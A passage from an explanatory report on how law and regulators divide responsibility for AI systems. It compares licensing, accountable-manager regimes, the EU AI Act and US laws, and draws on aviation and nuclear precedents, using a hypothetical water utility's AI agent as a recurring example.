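Licensing would have to work despite employers' power over their staff. A few companies employ most of the people who can train the largest models, and an engineer who refuses an order at one of them has few other places to do the same work. Sharma replies that a hospital can't force a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would be malpractice, and that a developer couldn't force its engineers to break their standards either. In practice, though, hospitals put plenty of pressure on doctors. Her reply is convincing for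 a flagrant order, such as one to skip a required test, but less so for a deadline that gradually cuts testing from six weeks to two.

A disciplinary panel also needs agreed methods to judge people against. Structural engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, but there is not yet an equivalent way to work out whether a model will behave properly in a new situation. Sharma answers that medicine has standards even though doctors don't always know why a drug works, and that a profession can ban the worst practices before it agrees on the best. She cites psychiatry's diagnostic manual as a good example of careful standard-setting, but one edition took thousands of experts six years. Even if an AI standard took three years, it would describe models that nobody used any more. A board could start with practices that change slowly, such as keeping test records and making sure a stop command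 works.

Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, found that American courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, thinks strict liability suits AI best for now. In the longer run, he would apply the malpractice standard only to questions that experts can't agree on, and ordinary negligence to the rest.

In an ordinary negligence case, a court can decide that a whole industry is careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few other tugs carried them. In a malpractice case, the court generally has to accept the profession's customary practice as the standard of care. Sharma presents this as a benefit, since it protects careful engineers from juries that don't understand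 the work. But if the leading developers all test their models too little, a professional standard would protect them because their inadequate testing would be the custom. Licensing should therefore not replace the company's own duties.

Borders are a smaller obstacle for products than for research. An American state can require a locally licensed engineer to approve a building that architects designed in Denmark. A country could likewise require a licensed signature on any AI agent sold to its water utilities, wherever the developer trained the model. The rule wouldn't cover a model that people download from abroad, or a dangerous training run in a country that doesn't require the licence. Gosier quotes Sharma, who similarly thinks the US won't slow AI development without an international agreement.

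### Naming one accountable manager

A regulator can also name the person who must answer for a risk, without waiting for AI engineering to become a profession. The UK has done this with bankers since 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by saying either that everyone had taken the decision together, which it called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", or that they hadn't known.

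Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must assign each important area of its business to a named manager, whom the regulator must approve before they start. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map showing that the statements leave no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Parliament extended similar rules to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

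The case closest to AI concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, many customers couldn't use their accounts, and full service didn't return until December. A sister company had built the system with dozens of subcontractors. In 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready.

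Abarca hadn't written the software and couldn't have inspected all of it. The regulator faulted him for accepting the supplier's assurances without enough evidence. A utility manager who buys an AI agent is in much the same position, and could reasonably be held responsible for what evidence they asked for and what they did when it was inadequate.

It is harder to say whether the regime has made banks safer. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, reviewed it in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that it had improved behaviour, but few firms would tell their regulator otherwise. Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers, which could mean that managers have become careful or that cases are hard to prove. Critics complain of slow approvals and paperwork, and in July 2025 the government set out to halve the burden.

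Financial regulators decided against creating a separate senior manager role for AI. They expect the managers already in charge of operations and risk to cover AI. This avoids the danger that everyone else stops thinking about AI once one person has the title, but it could leave an AI agent that serves several departments with no obvious owner. A bank's map of responsibilities should show such a gap if someone has listed the agent.

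### Accountable persons after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The fire spread up flammable cladding installed during a recent refurbishment, which had involved an architect, a main contractor, a cladding subcontractor and the building's managers. In its final report in September 2024, the public inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outer wall had thought someone else was responsible for ensuring the materials were safe.

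The Building Safety Act 2022 gives such duties to particular parties in England, with the strictest rules for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. During construction, the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor each have defined duties and must be competent to carry them out. The Building Safety Regulator must approve the plans before construction starts and check the finished building before anyone moves in. Afterwards an "accountable person", whoever owns the shared parts or has to repair them, must assess the risks of fire and collapse, keep records up to date and report dangerous incidents. Breaching these duties in a way that puts people at serious risk can lead to up to two years in prison.

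The "accountable person" is usually a company, a council or a housing association rather than an individual. An earlier version of the bill would have required a named building safety manager for each block, but ministers dropped this before the act passed, partly because residents would have had to pay for it. The threat of a fine on a company puts less pressure on any one person to read a report than the banking regime does, because that regime names individuals.

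The act's clearest effect so far has been delay. The regulator aimed to decide on plans for new blocks within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions often took more than twice as long. Builders caused some of the delay by submitting applications that didn't show how the building would meet the rules, which suggests that the checks were finding problems. Fatal fires in tall buildings are too rare for a few years of figures to show whether the act has saved lives. An AI regulator that had to approve every release would face similar delays, and AI products change far more often than buildings do.

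The inquiry did not think naming the duty holders was enough, so it also recommended protecting the title of fire engineer by law and setting up an independent body to regulate the profession. Anyone in the UK could call themselves a fire engineer, whatever their training. An accountable person who can't judge fire risk needs advice from someone who can, and who would lose their career if they gave bad advice to please a client.

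An AI developer could combine the two in a similar way. It would name the executive who decides whether to release a model, and that executive would need written advice from safety staff whose professional body could discipline them. Naming the executive could start soon, since it needs only a regulator able to judge whether the executive took reasonable steps, but the advice requirement has to wait until such a professional body exists. At the water utility, the named person should be the manager who decides what the agent may control, with the authority to switch it off and a budget to run the plant without it. A compliance officer without that authority and budget would be a poor choice.

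## How law divides duties among developers, deployers and regulators

The manager responsible for the water utility's AI agent needs to know which legal duties fall on the utility and which fall on its suppliers. The European Union has tried to settle this in one statute, the AI Act of 2024, which assigns each organisation a role with duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. The United States has no federal equivalent. Two states have passed laws on the developers of the largest models, older laws on drinking water and consumer protection cover part of what remains, and courts decide who pays after an accident.

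### Provider, deployer and model provider

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The software company that built the water agent is its provider, and the utility is the deployer. The developer of the underlying language model has a separate role because a model alone isn't a system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* compares such models to building blocks, which become part of an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

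The heaviest duties concern systems that the act classifies as high-risk. The provider of such a system must assess its risks, test and document it, make it keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider must also check the system against the act's requirements before selling it. For most infrastructure systems, the provider does this check without an outside auditor. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

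The deployer's duties are lighter, but they fit the chlorine example closely. The utility would have to follow the provider's instructions, keep the agent's logs for at least six months, and stop using the agent if it seemed dangerous. The people overseeing the agent would need competence, training, authority and support. An operator with 60 approvals in a shift arguably lacks that support. The utility would also have to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty would probably cover calibrating the chlorine sensor, although its wording fits statistical data better than physical equipment.

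Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

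Model providers can sign a code of practice to show how they comply, and it also divides duties within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. At a large developer, a board committee might oversee the risks, the executive in charge of training might own them, a chief risk officer might monitor them, and an internal auditor might check that the others had done their jobs. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles a British bank's map of responsibilities, except that no regulator has to approve the people assigned these responsibilities.

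### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire a provider's duties after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this happens:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can still allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

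Suppose the software company sells its agent only for running pumps when electricity is cheap, and an engineer at the utility connects it to the chlorine controls. If chlorine dosing is a high-risk use, the utility becomes the provider and has to test and document a system it didn't build, based on a model it has never seen. Removing a human approval step could also make the utility the provider if the software company's original assessment assumed the step would stay. If the assessment covered operation without approval, the utility would remain a deployer.

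The EU amended this rule in July 2026. The original provider must give the new one technical documentation, tell it about the system's known limitations and how it fails, and allow access for testing. Refusing can now lead to a fine. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that never expected its scheduling tool to be used for water treatment. Unfortunately, cautious lawyers will put the same prohibition in every contract, even when sales staff have hinted that such uses are allowed.

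Changes to the model itself follow a different rule. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 48 days on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, which is far more than a firm that makes software for waterworks would use.

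It could still weaken a safeguard by training the model further on a few thousand treatment manuals. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) found that neither the act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that such a smaller change complies with the act, so possibly nobody updates the model's documentation. If the finished agent is high-risk, the software company has to document the whole system anyway, so the gap matters most for agents that are not classified as high-risk.

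### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and setting up national authorities was taking longer than planned.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful practices; a duty to improve staff's understanding of AI |
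| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including infrastructure |
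| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, the utility's main duty under the act is to help its staff understand AI. The amendments weakened this duty, so companies now have to take measures that support "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

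Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. If the software company sells a single unit before that date, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards under the exemption. The exemption may not last long for an AI agent, since replacing the underlying language model is arguably a significant change. But it gives the company a reason to delay major improvements, including ones that would make the agent safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and this deadline will also cover systems intended for some publicly owned utilities.

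### Is the water agent high-risk?

The act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running essential services, including water supply. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines apply this rule only to utilities that their government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU law. A waterworks that isn't designated could install the same agent, and no one would have high-risk duties. A designated utility doesn't have to tell its suppliers about its status. It can ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents, but if it forgets, the software company may never learn that its product is high-risk.

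The software company's description of the agent also matters, because a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, optimisation or convenience don't qualify, so the company has a reason to advertise lower electricity bills and not mention disinfection. The July amendments limit this strategy. A system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This test fits chlorine recommendations well, and pump scheduling fairly well because it affects water pressure.

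The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle which AI systems are high-risk. It classes AI that serves as a pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only "enriches" the operator's decision.

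The chlorine agent resembles both grid systems because an operator checks its advice and people's health depends on it. A regulator should treat the agent as high-risk, because an operator who sees only the drifting sensor can't tell good advice from bad. The Commission consulted on its draft guidelines before the July amendments became law, so the final version may define high-risk systems differently.

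### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Fines for model providers under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

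New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's.

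Both laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. A company with a weak safety framework complies if it publishes and follows it. Disclosure still has some value, because insurers, customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. Neither law imposes duties on a utility that buys an AI agent, or on the software company that sells it, unless that company also trains very large models.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. Under the order, some states could also lose broadband funding. But only Congress or a court can override a state law,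 so a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

### The FTC and older powers

Federal agencies can also use laws that predate AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

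A deception case is easiest to bring against a company that has broken a promise. If a developer publishes a safety framework, as California requires, and then ignores it, the FTC can argue that the developer misled its customers. Deception would be harder to prove against a developer that promised very little. The agency could instead call a practice unfair, but then it has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. That argument is close to the one over negligence, and it is just as hard to decide how much testing is enough.

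The FTC's penalties are also slow. For a first offence under this general power, the agency usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks it. The inquiry may be more useful for the documents it produces than for any punishment.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned the same two companies about safety incidents. The Commission can rely on a statute written for general-purpose models, so it doesn't need to show that anyone misled a consumer.

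### The Homeland Security framework of 2024

The most direct American attempt to divide duties for AI in infrastructure is the Department of Homeland Security's framework of November 2024. It had five roles, each with its own recommendations:

- Compute providers should vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres and report suspicious activity.
- Developers should build in security, test models for dangerous capabilities, bias and ways of failing, and support independent assessments of the riskier ones.
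- Infrastructure operators should protect their systems and customers' data, tell the public how they use AI, and share what they learn about its performance.
- Civil society, including universities and consumer groups, should do research on testing and help to write standards.
- Governments should use AI responsibly themselves, support standards and work with other countries.

The third recommendation would have helped most at the water utility. A developer can't discover that its model relies on drifting sensors unless someone who has seen it happen reports it. But the voluntary framework offered no reward for reporting the problem and no protection from a lawsuit for admitting it.

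The framework came from the department's AI Safety and Security Board, formed in April 2024. Its 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia. On 20 January 2025, nine weeks after the framework was published, the new administration revoked the executive order behind the board, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which left the board with no members. A utility can still use the framework's list when negotiating a contract. Later guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about industrial equipment.

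### Who pays after harm

A new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers had argued for decades over whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

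An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it interacts with other products and whether it can keep learning after the sale. Since sensors often drift, an agent that relies on one sensor without a cross-check could well be defective.

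Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably hadn't existed when the product went on sale. This defence was poorly suited to software that changes every month. The new directive removes it where the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the software company learns in March that its agent relies on faulty sensors and hasn't issued a fix by June, it can't defend itself by pointing to the state of the product when it went on sale in January.

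People who fell ill from the water would probably sue the software company first. They could also sue the model's developer, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The utility could be strictly liable too, because tap water is probably a product. The operator's mistake wouldn't reduce what the software company owed the victims, but the company could later try to recover part of the money from the utility. In Shavell's terms, this compensates the victims and still gives the operator some incentive to take care.

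Few patients could explain what went wrong inside a language model. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These presumptions may matter more than the definition of software, because they make a developer that keeps poor records more likely to be held liable.

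In most member states, manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will no doubt use this defence, since even experts can't fully explain how their models behave. It should fail when a simple test would have revealed the defect, such as reliance on a single sensor.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If the agent wrecks the utility's pumps, the utility has to rely on its contract. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

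American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, which disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind courts in other states. Someone who drank contaminated water might therefore be able to sue the software company for a defective product in one state, have to prove negligence in another, and find that a city-owned utility has partial immunity in a third.

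### What regulators have to do

Under the AI Act, each member state must appoint supervisory authorities with enough money and enough staff who understand AI. One of these authorities, not the AI Office, would supervise the water agent. The July amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems whose model and application come from the same company, but excluded infrastructure. The AI Office would still supervise the model inside the agent. If a national investigator suspects the model is at fault and can't get the information from its developer, the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

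The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, order the company to give access to a system and explain it, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses. When a national authority asks it to act, the Office has up to four months to reply, which is a long time if the system is dangerous.

Staffing may be the weaker point. The amended act provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the budget might not supply them. In 2025 the office had a little over 125 staff for all its work, including research and industrial policy. It can recover the cost of an investigation from a company, but only after establishing that the company broke the rules.

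In the United States, state regulators normally enforce federal drinking-water law. Every three years, they must inspect most community water systems that draw from rivers or lakes, checking the source, treatment, equipment and operators. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its attempt to add cybersecurity to these inspections, and no federal rule now clearly requires an inspector to ask what an AI agent at the plant can control. Many inspectors wouldn't know what to ask, and the agent's developer has no duty to tell them.

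Clear duties and adequate information don't guarantee that a regulator acts. In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a local river. The state's environmental regulator wrongly told the city that it didn't need to treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes reached people's taps. A task force appointed by the governor found that regulator primarily responsible for the crisis. The EPA's inspector general found that the EPA had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order by June 2015, seven months before it issued one. The state paid $600 million of the $626 million main settlement with residents.

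An AI regulator could fail as regulators did in the Flint water crisis, by accepting a company's reassurance or waiting for another agency to act first. Both failures would be harder to hide if a named official had to answer warnings by a deadline.

### How far countries have allocated responsibility

Most countries have less law on the subject than the EU. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed public arrangements for advanced AI in 24 countries, using 22 indicators and information available up to 31 August.

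| Arrangement | Share of countries where it is "relatively stable" |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Permissions, responsibility and tracing for AI agents | About a third |
| Boundaries of responsibility among those involved in AI | About a quarter |
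| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limits on what deployed systems may do | About a fifth |

More than half the countries have general rules, but only about six have settled who is responsible for what. This is plausible because ministers find it easier to announce principles than to tell a particular industry that it must pay. Qiao and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's real control over a system, access to information and ability to respond. A water utility would then be responsible for its sensors but not for training the model.

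The figures need some caution because 13 of the 24 countries have high incomes and the sample wasn't meant to represent the world. The assessment covers institutions and policies as well as laws, and it draws on published material, so a country with good documents that nobody follows could score well. The report is a World Internet Conference project, and its contributors include AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, which have an interest in how the law divides duties.

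### The water utility after a failure

Suppose an American version of the utility takes its water from a river. Under federal rules, the chlorine in water leaving the plant must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. At three in the morning, the operator approves the agent's proposed cut in chlorine. The true level falls to 0.15, while the drifting sensor shows 0.3. Shortly after seven, the utility breaks the law without knowing it, because it checks compliance with the same sensor the agent relied on.

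The rule applies no matter who recommended the dose, so the utility can't shift responsibility for a breach to the software company. EU law sets no minimum chlorine level, and some Dutch utilities use no chlorine, but European suppliers must still keep harmful bacteria out of the water. On both continents, the utility is answerable for the water even if it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for the agent.

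Several deadlines begin once people fall ill and the cause starts to emerge. The European column shows the deadlines that apply if the high-risk rules already cover the agent.

| Deadline | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The utility tells the software company, then the national AI authority | |
| 24 hours | A utility designated as critical reports a significant disruption | The utility warns the public of an outbreak |
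| End of next business day | | The utility tells the state regulator |
| 72 hours | | From 2027, a large model developer reports to New York, if the law covers the incident |
| 10 days | The software company reports a death | |
| 15 days | The software company reports other serious harm to health | A model developer reports to California, if the law covers the incident |

The California and New York deadlines probably wouldn't apply. SB 53 covers incidents such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The water agent acted within its permissions, but it gave bad advice and a person accepted it. The state water regulator would hear about the low chlorine, but might never learn that an AI system had recommended it.

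Nobody in the United States is clearly obliged to warn the other utilities that use the same agent. Some states require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers they discover after a sale, but the software company can argue that the sensor was at fault. The model's developer may not know that its model runs a waterworks, and the regulator has no list of which utilities bought the agent. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the act's rules has to correct it and inform deployers. That duty doesn't apply either if the company successfully described the agent as an optimisation tool.

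The law leaves a similar gap around the stop command. The provider of a high-risk system must make it possible for a person to interrupt it, and the deployer must appoint someone able to do so. Neither duty clearly covers testing, on the utility's own pumps, whether queued commands still go through after a stop. An American utility has no AI-specific duty to run such a test. Until the law changes, the utility's best protection is a contract that requires the software company to report failures at other sites and to take part in a test of the stop command before the agent controls anything.

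## What aviation and nuclear power show about regulators and companies

A water utility may need a clause in its contract to find out that the AI agent it uses has failed at another plant. Airlines can rely on the law to learn about defects found elsewhere. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, explains that American airlines and repair stations must report serious defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order every operator of the same aircraft to inspect or repair it. Nuclear regulators rely more on holding one company responsible for each site and requiring it to prove that a reactor is safe before starting it. Proposals for regulating AI often borrow from one industry or the other.

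### From the manufacturer to the pilot

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA certificate. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The airline is responsible for keeping the aircraft fit to fly, even if it pays another company for maintenance. A licensed mechanic signs for each repair. The captain, who also needs a licence, decides whether the aircraft is safe to take off and has final authority in the air.

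Everyone in this chain depends on what others have written down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a case in Indonesia where the written record was incomplete. In late 2017 a Florida repair shop rebuilt an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which an aircraft meets the air. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted the sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. A third pilot, in the cockpit by chance, told the crew which switches would stop the software. The captain logged the warning messages but not the use of the switches. The next morning a new crew faced the same fault without that information, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

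Several people in this chain probably fell short of their duties. Investigators found that the mechanic's photographs of the repair showed a different aircraft, and the FAA later revoked the repair shop's certificate. But MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two sensors, much as the chlorine agent does, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In March 2019 the same software caused an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. Pilots and mechanics had well-defined duties, but the pilots had to handle a failure that came from Boeing's design and that Boeing had not told them about.

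### Why the FAA lets manufacturers check their own designs

American aviation regulators have used private individuals to inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. Under the current programme, which the FAA set up in 2005, a manufacturer can appoint some of its own employees to act for the FAA. These employees check whether a design meets the rules, but the manufacturer still pays and supervises them.

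The FAA delegates certification work mainly because of cost and expertise. Its certification service has about 1,350 staff and a budget of about $260 million to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing alone has about 1,500 designees. Replacing them with full-time FAA engineers at $200,000 each would cost $300 million a year, more than the service's whole budget. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than an outsider could, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

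The FAA meant to delegate routine work and handle anything new or safety-critical itself. This requires its staff to recognise such features, often from documents the manufacturer wrote.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing the company had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and each engineer had to supervise more than 60 designees, the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

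Boeing had added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled. In March 2016 it redesigned MCAS to act in more situations. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic.

The US rule against catastrophic single failures should have made it hard to certify a system that depended on one sensor. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some designees knew of this test, but no rule required them to report it to the FAA.

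The programme also made it harder for designees to speak to the regulator. Designees had previously dealt directly with a contact at the FAA, but now they went through Boeing's managers. This saved the FAA from answering many routine questions, but it kept safety concerns inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of designees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

The FAA first received full details of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 it had already estimated that the aircraft posed a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit, and that there would be roughly 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It still judged that new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019, but the second crash happened in March.

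In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process let them approve an aircraft whose MCAS software the regulator didn't understand. Boeing argued that MCAS had already worked on a military tanker, as Kroll and colleagues recount, but the tanker's version compared two sensors instead of relying on one. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing a model's good record in office work as evidence that it can run a waterworks.

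Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that excessive delegation had weakened safety. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary thought delegation was effective and should continue, with more independence for designees. It also concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't have made it safer.

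An international review panel thought FAA specialists would probably have found the danger if they had known how MCAS worked. This suggests that the FAA's lack of information did more harm than the choice of who did the calculations. More FAA engineers would have helped only if they had seen the simulator result.

The FAA's independence was also in doubt, because its managers had overruled their own specialists on a separate problem with the MAX's rudder cables. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

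### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each designee and can remove them.
- A manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with designees' work, including by giving them conflicting duties.
- FAA advisers must be available to talk directly with designees.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how automated systems can fail, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.
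- The FAA may not pay its staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

According to Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA can also no longer delegate work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. This rule directly addresses the four-second assumption. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from counting an operator's approval as a safeguard until somebody had tested whether operators on a busy shift catch bad advice.

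The FAA also has to protect its own tests from the companies it regulates. In December 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again.

It is too early to say whether the act has made new designs safer, because manufacturers certify so few of them. Boeing's problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, a factory error that the rules on design would not have caught. A month later, an expert panel created by the act found a gap between what Boeing's executives said about safety and what employees experienced. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some of its own aircraft. The company and the agency take alternate weeks, which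 lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

### Prime responsibility at a nuclear plant

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to ensure that prime responsibility for a nuclear plant's safety rests with the licence holder, normally the company that operates the plant. Under the safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the licence holder can't delegate this responsibility. If it hires a contractor to test a valve, for example, it is still responsible for the valve's safety. The regulator doesn't take over the responsibility by approving the plant.

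The operator also has to show that a reactor is safe before starting it. In the United States, it submits a detailed safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff question it and can refuse a licence. In February 2012, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The company then had to show that the first reactor met 398 criteria before the NRC allowed it to load fuel in August 2022.

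Once a plant is running, NRC rules require the operator to get approval before making certain changes, such as those that would raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally or make a new kind of accident possible. The operator can replace many parts without approval as long as it records why approval isn't needed.

The principle doesn't guarantee that companies or regulators do their jobs. The Japanese company TEPCO had prime responsibility for safety at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but it didn't build defences against one, and nobody made it do so. A tsunami about that high hit in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulators had come to serve the industry's interests.

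### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Most countries with nuclear power make the operator alone liable for harm to the public, whether or not it was careless. Lawyers call this channelling. After Fukushima, a Tokyo court rejected a claim against the companies that had built the reactors because Japanese law put all the liability on TEPCO.

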